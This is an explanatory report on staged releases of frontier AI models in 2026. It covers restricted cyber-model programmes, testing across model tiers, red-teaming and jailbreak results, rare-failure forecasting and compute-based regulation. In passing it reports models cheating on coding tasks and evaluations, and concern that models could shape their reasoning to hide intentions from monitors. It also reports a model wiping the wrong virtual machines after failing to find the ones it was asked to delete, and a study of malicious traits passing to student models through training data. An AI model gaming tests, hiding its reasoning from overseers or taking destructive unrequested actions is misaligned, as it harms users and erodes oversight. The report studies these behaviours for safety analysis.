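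Some companies don't want a supplier to keep any of their data. Anthropic has described a system that would run the same automatic checks on records stored on the customer's own servers. Until it is ready, some vetted security customers can use Mythos 5.2 without Anthropic retaining their data. Anthropic will therefore have the least information about some of the users with the fewest safeguards, so it has to rely more on having chosen them well.

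### Google's Fairwind Program and Flash Cyber models

On 21 July 2026, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of its small, fast and cheap Flash model tuned to find and repair software flaws. Google limited it to governments and trusted partners, who could use it only through CodeMender, Google's software for repairing code (Google DeepMind, 2026). Providing the model only inside a tool limits what partners can do with it.

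Google's restricted model, Flash Cyber, was only somewhat better at finding software flaws than its public model, 3.5 Flash. Google tested both on V8, the part of its Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. According to Quartz (2026), Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed flaws, 3.5 Flash found 47 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. On this test the public model found 85% as many flaws as the restricted one, so keeping Flash Cyber from criminals reduced the danger only slightly. The two models may differ more in other skills, such as writing repairs.

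On 2 September Google turned the arrangement into a standing programme named Fairwind, with more than 650 partners and a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. It launched the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same day. The two models share a technical foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026). Google's head of security argues in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) that large frontier models can be too expensive to run over all of a company's code, while smaller open-weight models may struggle with complicated repairs. Google offers a tuned Flash model to address both problems.

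Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the terms for partners' access to the model. Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may use the model for defence and academic research, including authorized simulated attacks. They may give access only to their own security teams, must track which employees use the model and how, and may not share or resell it.

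### Thirteen days for Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon first through the Fairwind programme. It announced the model on 30 September and gave its own teams and trusted defenders in the programme a version without cybersecurity safeguards, while the public would get a version with them. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported that outside and internal teams had attacked the safeguards and that Google was still adjusting them in response to early testers. Google also had monitors that watched the model's reasoning and actions and could stop it.

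Google released Argon widely on 13 October. Kavukcuoglu announced that it was available to everyone, but *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (Oberoi, 2026) specified that consumers needed a Pro or Ultra subscription and developers a paid account. Google had originally said that only Ultra subscribers and paying developers would get it first, so the release reached more people than planned.

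Thirteen days is long enough to correct a classifier that blocks too much, but very short for repairing software. According to Anthropic, serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, so a Fairwind partner that found one on its first day with Argon might still have been repairing it when the public got the model. The partners kept some advantage after that, because the public version had safeguards and theirs did not.

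### Anthropic's pause in November

A developer can also hold off on widening access. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the reason, which was that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to everyone three weeks earlier, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also describes the pause as applying to new models.

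The six weeks in Johnson's headline refer to a separate decision to postpone the training of a model, which ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. Amodei set a condition for ending the pause on releases but gave no date.

Anthropic had judged its classifiers good enough for Fable 5 in June, but the same classifiers can be too weak for a stronger model because each attack that gets past them does more damage. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had delayed giving its own staff full use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In that case, the company staged access among its employees before involving any outside partner.

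The pause is better evidence than most that a company delayed launches for safety, because Anthropic named a specific fault in its own product and Amodei called the delays costly. Outsiders still can't check how long Anthropic would have waited to launch anyway.

### How long a head start lasts

Defenders have a head start until attackers can use an equally capable model without safeguards. The head start can outlast a public release if the safeguards are good, but it ends once an equally capable open-weight model is available, because users can remove that model's safeguards.

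Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates, as of 16 October 2026, that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the closed frontier. A gap of that length, starting from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, ends between 7 October and 7 November.

A defender needs part of this time to get access and part of it to act:

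time to spare = G − A − R

G is the time before attackers have an equal model, A is how long the defender waits for access, and R is how long it takes to find, verify and patch a flaw and install the patch. If a defender needs 30 days to find a flaw, 30 to verify and report it, 14 to patch it and 60 to get the patch onto users' machines, R is 134 days. Only the 14-day figure comes from Anthropic's data, and the others are guesses.

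| When the defender got access | Wait (A) | Time to spare if G is 4 months (122 days) | Time to spare if G is 6.5 months (198 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April, first Glasswing partners | 0 days | −12 days | 64 days |
| 2 June, second group | 56 days | −68 days | 8 days |
| 6 October, wider application programme | 182 days | −194 days | −118 days |

At six and a half months, the first partners have two months to spare, the second group has almost none, and those who applied in October are too late. Some early partners had more time because they had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. The order of admission therefore matters a great deal, and installing patches faster helps as much as getting access earlier. If users installed patches in 10 days instead of 60, every figure in the table would improve by 50 days.

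The four-month column uses the low end of an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. On short tasks, an earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

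Neither estimate directly measures when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. If that jump is hard to copy, the head start will last longer. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

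Uren (2026) went further on 26 June, arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had closed the gap. Uren agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries, including the US and the UK, that it was no longer possible to keep such abilities from attackers. AISI's tests suggest this was premature, because the best open-weight model of that month matched models from before Mythos Preview, but Uren is right that the restriction can only delay attackers.

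Patches can help attackers, since comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published these fixes but not yet shipped them to users. A flaw therefore remains dangerous after a patch is published, and perhaps becomes more so, until users install the patch.

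### How many flaws defenders found and fixed

By 22 May, after about six weeks, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme's first update. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The update gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

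The figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use, are more complete. Anthropic scanned this software separately and publishes the number of flaws it has reported to the people who maintain each project. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
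|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of flaws without a known patch tripled. At three a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the rest, even with no new reports.

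The real position is probably somewhat better than the count suggests. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those repairs. The count also includes minor flaws, and 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. But a patch counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if few users have installed it. The November figures also cover all Claude models, so they don't isolate Mythos Preview's contribution.

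Finding software flaws now takes less time than reviewing and patching them. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to write patches. Companies that repair their own code work much faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that used the publicly available Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

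An early count by VulnCheck, an outside security company, was more modest. It found 40 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws that credited Anthropic's researchers, only one of which named Glasswing. The catalogue lags behind the work because entries often appear only after a repair. By November, Anthropic's reports had led to 230 entries.

Restricted access to Mythos Preview helped some defenders, and Firefox is the best documented example. Open-source software had too few people to check and repair the flaws, so a longer restricted stage would have helped mainly if it had also brought in more people to do that work.

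### Who gets early access

All eleven organisations that Anthropic named in April are headquartered in the United States, and ten are large companies. One objection is that early access makes strong organisations stronger. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security services, so a better model gives them an advantage over smaller rivals. JPMorganChase could check its systems months before a bank in Kenya or Poland could. Amazon, Google and Microsoft used Mythos Preview and also sold partners access to it through their cloud services.

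Anthropic's announcements suggest that it chooses partners by how many other people depend on their software. For most of the 150 organisations it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small hospital that uses Windows benefits too. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, let maintainers apply for access and offered other customers' security teams its tools for finding flaws. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to eventually need the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

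This answer is convincing for shared software, but much less so for software made for a single organisation. Microsoft won't repair a booking system that a hospital paid a local firm to write, for example. The hospital has to wait for wider access to the model, and by then attackers may have a similar one.

Google gives a similar reason for prioritizing governments, operators of essential services and makers of widely used technology as partners. Other Google Cloud customers can run CodeMender with publicly available models, and they probably lose little by doing so if the V8 result is typical. Google has also funded 35 clinics, all in the United States, that offer free security help to hospitals, schools and local utilities.

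Google has been less open about how it selects partners. It published no selection criteria when it announced 3.5 Flash Cyber, as TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* pointed out. Fairwind now has published terms, but organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, which makes applying easier for existing customers and gives others a reason to become customers.

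Developers have a reason to keep the first group small, because each added partner is another way for access to leak. If each partner had a one in a thousand chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 partners, 18% with 200 and 48% with 650. A leak need not be a disaster, since the developer can cut off the leaked account once it notices. But vetting could not prevent leaks among hundreds of thousands of users, so access on that scale needs safeguards on the model itself.

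Selection has become more open. Anthropic invited its first partners, but since 6 October security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Glasswing's members have moved into the same scheme, and life scientists can apply through a separate programme. Anthropic still decides who qualifies. In April it suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the best home for such large security projects. That body could also choose who gets early access, so developers would no longer have to decide whether to admit their own customers, suppliers and competitors.

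## What is tested at each tier and stage

Developers usually test the largest model in a family most thoroughly and rely partly on those results to assess the smaller ones. This is fairly safe for abilities, since a smaller model can seldom do dangerous work that the larger one cannot. It is much less reliable for behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or cheating on a task, because behaviour depends on how the developer trained each model.

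### The policies that decide how much testing a model gets

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a written policy based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and a Critical model could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous one. The framework also covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of further AI.

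In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Most models launched under ASL-2. For a model that might help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, ASL-3 required safeguards robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. It set seven criteria for showing this robustness.

Anthropic's policy required a full assessment only when a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed that way. A model met this test if its gains in risky subjects were equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), or if six months of further training and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic could therefore release several modest upgrades between full assessments, but the six-month rule limited how long they could accumulate without one.

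### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the middle and small models of its 4.5 generation, two weeks apart in autumn 2025, under different safety levels. The table draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for each model.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety level | ASL-3 | ASL-2 |
| Reason | Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3 risks | Anthropic ruled them out |
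| Tests of dangerous abilities | Automated, for ASL-3 and ASL-4 | Automated, mainly for ASL-3 |
| Cybersecurity | Several benchmarks and simulated networks | A subset of the tests |
| Ability to sabotage work secretly | Three tests | One test |
| Study of the model's internal workings | Yes | None described |
| Length of the system card | About 150 pages | About 40 pages |

Sonnet 4.5 was not "notably more capable" by the policy's definition, so it did not need a full assessment. Anthropic gave it ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it outscored Claude Opus 4.1, which already had them.

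For Haiku, Anthropic ran no trials with human participants and no sessions with expert attackers. It compared Haiku mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, the previous generation's middle model, which had launched under ASL-2 in May. Haiku solved 36.6% of the hard programming tasks and Sonnet 4 solved 36.7%, both below the 50% threshold. Haiku solved 15 of 32 cybersecurity challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 22. Haiku scored clearly lower on three of five biology evaluations. It scored higher on one virology task (0.76 against 0.60) but lower on a similar one (0.17 against 0.58).

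Together, these results support Anthropic's decision, but they also make Haiku's rating depend on Sonnet 4's. If Anthropic had underestimated Sonnet 4, it would have underestimated Haiku in the same way, and there was no human trial to reveal the mistake.

Behaviour did not consistently improve or worsen with model size, so nobody could have worked out Haiku's results from Sonnet's. According to the launch text carried by CMSWire, Haiku did better than both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 on Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users. But Haiku cheated on 6% of a set of coding problems chosen because earlier models had cheated on them, compared with 1% for Sonnet 4.5. On tasks impossible to complete honestly, Haiku cheated 30% of the time and Sonnet 53%. Haiku treated opposing political views unequally in 10% of paired requests, compared with 3.3% for Sonnet.

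Anthropic has since changed the policy. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the version adopted in February 2026 relies less on fixed thresholds and more on overall judgements of risk, with regular reports covering all of Anthropic's models together. Smaller models still get their own system cards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model did not advance Anthropic's capability frontier, because Opus and Mythos models were stronger. Anthropic nevertheless rated its alignment risk, the risk from the model's own misbehaviour, higher than that of earlier Sonnets, though still very low.

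### GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers all three tiers of GPT-5.6 and rates each one High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. No smaller member of an OpenAI family had received a High rating before. The tests behind the ratings did not all cover the same models.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing disallowed requests | Tested | Tested | Tested |
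| Resisting instructions hidden in web pages or files | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Biology and cybersecurity tests for High | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Cybersecurity test for Critical | Tested | Inferred from Sol | Inferred from Sol |
| Control over its own written reasoning | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Forecast of unsafe answers in ordinary use | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Outside tests of dangerous abilities | Tested | None reported | None reported |

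To rule out the Critical level, OpenAI had Sol search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, with a large computing budget. Sol worked for days at a time and found real weaknesses, but it never produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI inferred that Terra and Luna were also below Critical because they scored lower on simpler tests. Sol solved 96.7% of a set of security challenges, while Terra scored between Sol and the older GPT-5.5, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

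This reasoning is sound for a task that Sol cannot do at all. For a task that Sol sometimes completes, price matters too. Suppose Sol succeeds in 10% of attempts and Luna in 3%. Luna cost a fifth as much when OpenAI announced the family, so an attacker could buy five attempts with Luna for the price of one with Sol. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Luna would then give the attacker a better chance of success for the same money, which is a good reason to put strong safeguards on cheap tiers.

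Several other results did not follow model size. Terra resisted hidden instructions best in one test, scoring 0.946 against 0.910 for Sol and 0.897 for Luna. Terra also scored highest on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, at 84.1% when refusals counted as correct answers, though the test has only 60 questions. Sol followed instructions about how to write its reasoning more often than earlier models did, in 1.3% of cases at a typical length compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5, while Terra stayed at the older models' low level. OpenAI tracks this figure because a model that can shape its reasoning might learn to hide its intentions from a monitor.

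The safeguards also differ by tier. Sol and Terra have classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause an answer for checking. Luna uses an older kind that reads only the text. A second model reviews anything either kind flags. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the whole system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI did not break these figures down by tier, so they do not show how much protection Luna loses.

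The model in a tier can also change after its first tests. In August, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna and rated them High again, with the same safeguards. For a time, users of the company's coding tool had the July versions while others had the August versions under the same names.

### Traits that a small model can inherit from its teacher

Distillation gives developers another reason to test each tier's behaviour. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that a student model can pick up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to the trait.

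In one experiment, the researchers told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a student model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal in 12% of answers before training and about 60% afterwards. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to give malicious answers, and the researchers also filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while students of ordinary teachers almost never did.

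The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models (models before their final training). Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If two models start from the same parameters, a small training step that makes the student imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, so the student picks up the teacher's other traits too. If their starting parameters differ, the step does not move the student towards the teacher in this way. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that the effect was fragile even between matching models, and that rewording the prompts in the training data usually suppressed it.

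A small tier that starts from random parameters should therefore be fairly safe from hidden traits. A model made by pruning its teacher keeps many of the teacher's parameters and may be at greater risk, though these experiments did not test pruned models. This distinction does not apply to traits visible in the training text. If a teacher flatters users in its answers, any student trained on those answers can learn to flatter.

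### Attacks on the safeguards before launch

Testing a model's abilities shows how much harm it could do without safeguards, so developers test the safeguards separately. Their main concern is the universal jailbreak, an attack that works unchanged on many harmful requests.

OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to test GPT-5.6 with automated attacks, measured on the Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020. That is about 80 years on one chip, or a month on a thousand. At $2 an hour, it would cost $1.4 million, which is affordable for a large company but far more than most outside researchers could pay.

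OpenAI tested the best attack it found on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the attack and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely affected the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The final result shows that OpenAI closed one known gap, but it is weak evidence about attacks that the search did not find.

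Four private companies also attacked the safeguards for more than a month from 3 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed everything they reported before the general release on 9 July. AISI, the UK's testing body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block these jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

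AISI's testers could see how the safeguards judged each attempt, which a real attacker cannot, and this probably made them much faster. OpenAI had a good reason to give them this access, since it helps testers find more faults in a short time. But it means "within hours" is not an estimate of how long a real attacker would need.

Anthropic reported that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the faults they find, produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours. AISI made progress towards one during a brief initial testing period. One partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful requests about cyberattacks, even when they were combined with 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

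These figures cannot be used to rank the two companies' safeguards, because the testers had different access, amounts of time and definitions of success. But in both cases AISI got further than the headline figure for hours of testing would suggest, so the testers' skill and what they can see probably matter more than how long they spend.

### The access given to outside evaluators

Before 2026, an outside evaluator typically got a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks. The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show why this access can be insufficient. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete alone, found that Sol cheated too often in its tests for the result to be a robust measure of the model's ability. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, partly from other test results and incident reports that OpenAI shared. Without access to OpenAI's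 records, METR would have had much weaker grounds for a conclusion.

In the autumn of 2026, both companies gave evaluators more access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed people from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff already had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

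OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This kind of access lets evaluators examine a model during the weeks or months when only the developer's staff use it, a stage that system cards cover poorly. It could also let them check whether the developer was justified in applying findings about a large tier to a small one. Each company still chooses its evaluators and agrees with them on what they may see, so their independence depends partly on whether they would give up access over a disagreement.

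### What a small stage can reveal

A limited preview is good at revealing common problems. OpenAI used the preview of GPT-5.6 partly to learn whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. If the safeguards wrongly block 1% of sessions, a preview with 100,000 sessions produces about 1,000 examples to study.

Rare problems are much harder to find. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of sessions. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

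(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n sessions without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. The table applies this to a service with 100 million sessions a day.

| Sessions without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures a day after full release |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | Up to 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | Up to 3,000 |
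| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | Up to 30 |

A preview with 1,000 users who each run ten sessions a day reaches 100,000 sessions in ten days. Reaching 10 million would take almost three years, or ten days with a hundred times as many users.

The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure and that later users resemble the early ones. The second assumption is not true of attackers, and the 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing on Fable 5 are better evidence about them. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to three per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a thousand equally skilled attackers who each spent ten hours could find up to 30.

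Developers can learn about rare failures without waiting for them by replaying old conversations. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the newer model, Sol, write the last answer again, and used a program to label the results. OpenAI forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would break its rules on harassment. At that rate, a preview with 10,000 answers would have had a 42% chance of containing no such answers. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.2. Replaying covers only what people asked the older model, so it can miss failures that arise when people use the newer model's new abilities.

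OpenAI did the same with its own staff's coding sessions. It forecast that Sol would more often take serious actions that users had not asked for, such as deleting data, though still rarely. It then monitored real use inside the company and found an increase of similar size. In one case, Sol could not find three virtual machines that a user wanted deleted, so it wiped three others. Staff often ran Sol at its highest effort settings, which OpenAI suspects made the problem more common. A stage limited to employees can thus reveal a rare fault sooner than ordinary use would, but it may overstate how often customers will encounter it.

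The other way is to extrapolate from probabilities too small to observe. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed this method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). From a model's token probabilities, a researcher can calculate how likely it is to give a particular harmful answer even if it never does so in the test. Some prompts are far riskier than others, and with more prompts the riskiest one gets worse. Jones and colleagues found that this happens in a regular way:

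−ln p_max ≈ a × n^(−b)

Here p_max is the probability of the harmful answer for the riskiest of n prompts, and a and b are numbers fitted to the test results. Suppose the probability is 1 in 500 million for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 1 in 1.2 million for the riskiest of 1,000. The left side then falls from 20 to 14, or by 30%. If it keeps falling by 30% with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest of a million prompts will produce the harmful answer about once in 120 tries. A developer who only counted failures among the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen none.

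The forecasts stayed accurate for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as the researchers had tested. They assume that users' prompts come from the same mix as the test prompts. That is reasonable for accidental failures but much less so for attackers, who keep trying new kinds of prompts.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

A developer can also call a release a test when the public can already use the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025, first to paying subscribers and developers. A few days later, it opened the model to everyone who used the Gemini app. Google had not published a model card, its name for a system card, by then.

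Tulsee Doshi, who led Gemini's products, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had held back the model card because the release was experimental, meant to get feedback before a full launch, and that Google had already tested the model's safety internally. Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the first release, and made the model generally available on 17 June.

The card came out two months before general availability, but by then people had used the model for three weeks without knowing which dangerous abilities Google had tested for or what it had found. In 2023, Google and other companies had promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on all significant new public models. The experimental label would be a weak reason to exempt a model in a free consumer app from that promise, because the risk to users depends on what the model can do and how many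 people have it.

### Which members of a family the law covers

The main laws on frontier models define them by training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission can also apply this label to a model trained with less compute. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report on each such model by the time they release it. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

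For a hypothetical family of three models, each trained on 20 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D gives the following training compute totals.

| Parameters used per token | Training operations | Over the EU line | Over California's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Distillation can raise a small model's compute count, because the AI Act's introductory text counts the generation of synthetic training data. If the largest model generated 5 trillion of the smallest model's training tokens, at 2 × 10¹² operations per token, that alone would take 10²⁵ operations and put the smallest model over the EU line.

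Real frontier models can also fall below California's threshold. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that "most" leaves room for Fable and Mythos to have used more. Even so, SB 53 did not require a report on most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less willing developer with equally efficient methods could lawfully publish nothing about a very capable model.

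Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also said that a limit of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models, and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ instead since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believed it trained models more efficiently.

A lower compute threshold would cover more models, but compute would remain a rough guide to danger. Pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text before its later training, has a similar weakness. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of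 ability. OpenAI rated Luna High because of the abilities it showed in tests, and a law based only on the size of its training run might not have covered it.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, allows for model families. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has been through a full risk assessment. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant quick benchmarks and have no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could raise the risk. The developer can then skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise expects.

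This route suits a small tier released after or alongside a large one, and it saves scarce evaluators from repeating work. It could be hard to apply to GPT-5.6, because Terra beat Sol on one biology test, perhaps by chance, and Luna lacks one of Sol's safeguards. Under the code, OpenAI would have to show that neither difference matters before it could rely on outside evaluations of Sol for Terra and Luna. A developer that releases its smallest model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, has no larger model from the same family to use as a reference and would need to use an older model, as Anthropic did for Haiku 4.5.

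## How launches are limited by country, and what excluded users lose

A developer can keep a model out of a country by checking each user's internet address, account or device, or by writing the exclusion into a licence. People can get round all of these restrictions, some much more easily than others. A company usually risks more by trying than a student does.

### Internet addresses, accounts and devices

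Every request to a server carries the internet address to send the answer to. Databases match most addresses to a country, so a developer can refuse requests from countries outside the launch. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy this way in 2023. A virtual private network (VPN) gets around the check by sending traffic through a computer in another country. It takes a few minutes to set up and costs a few dollars a month. Developers can block the addresses of known VPNs, but VPN companies keep adding new ones.

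An account can tie a user to a country more firmly. Early ChatGPT users needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country, according to *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024). Even so, many scientists in blocked countries used it. Bao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise abstracts that ChatGPT had polished, then ran it on preprints (papers posted before peer review). By August 2023, about 12.6% of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer it.

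More than 80% of the preprints from blocked countries came from China, where scientists have more reason to want help because they write in a second language. Bao and colleagues therefore also ran the comparison using only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still found more use where ChatGPT was blocked. But scientists are probably better than most people at getting around a block, so casual users may well have given up.

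Paying customers also give a card number and a billing address. Checking these probably works better against businesses than against individuals, who can borrow a foreign card. A company that lies about where it is based risks losing its account and any product it has built on the model.

App stores show each user the apps for their account's country, and changing that country usually requires a local means of payment. This restricts only the app. Italy banned the Chinese chatbot app DeepSeek within 72 hours in early 2025, but anyone could still download the model's weights, as CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) points out. A manufacturer can also leave a feature off the devices it sells in a region. Meta sold its Ray-Ban smart glasses in Europe without their AI features, according to CEPA, a think tank. A VPN can't unlock the feature if access depends on where the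 owner bought the glasses.

### Why an API and an app can open on different dates

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a model without going through the developer's own app. A developer that offers a consumer app has to handle age checks, privacy notices and complaints, often in the local language. An API customer is usually a business that signs a contract, builds its own product and takes on many of these duties itself. A developer may therefore be ready to offer the API in a country well before the app.

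Regulators can also block a chatbot without blocking other products that use the same company's technology. When Italy blocked ChatGPT, programmers there could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024).

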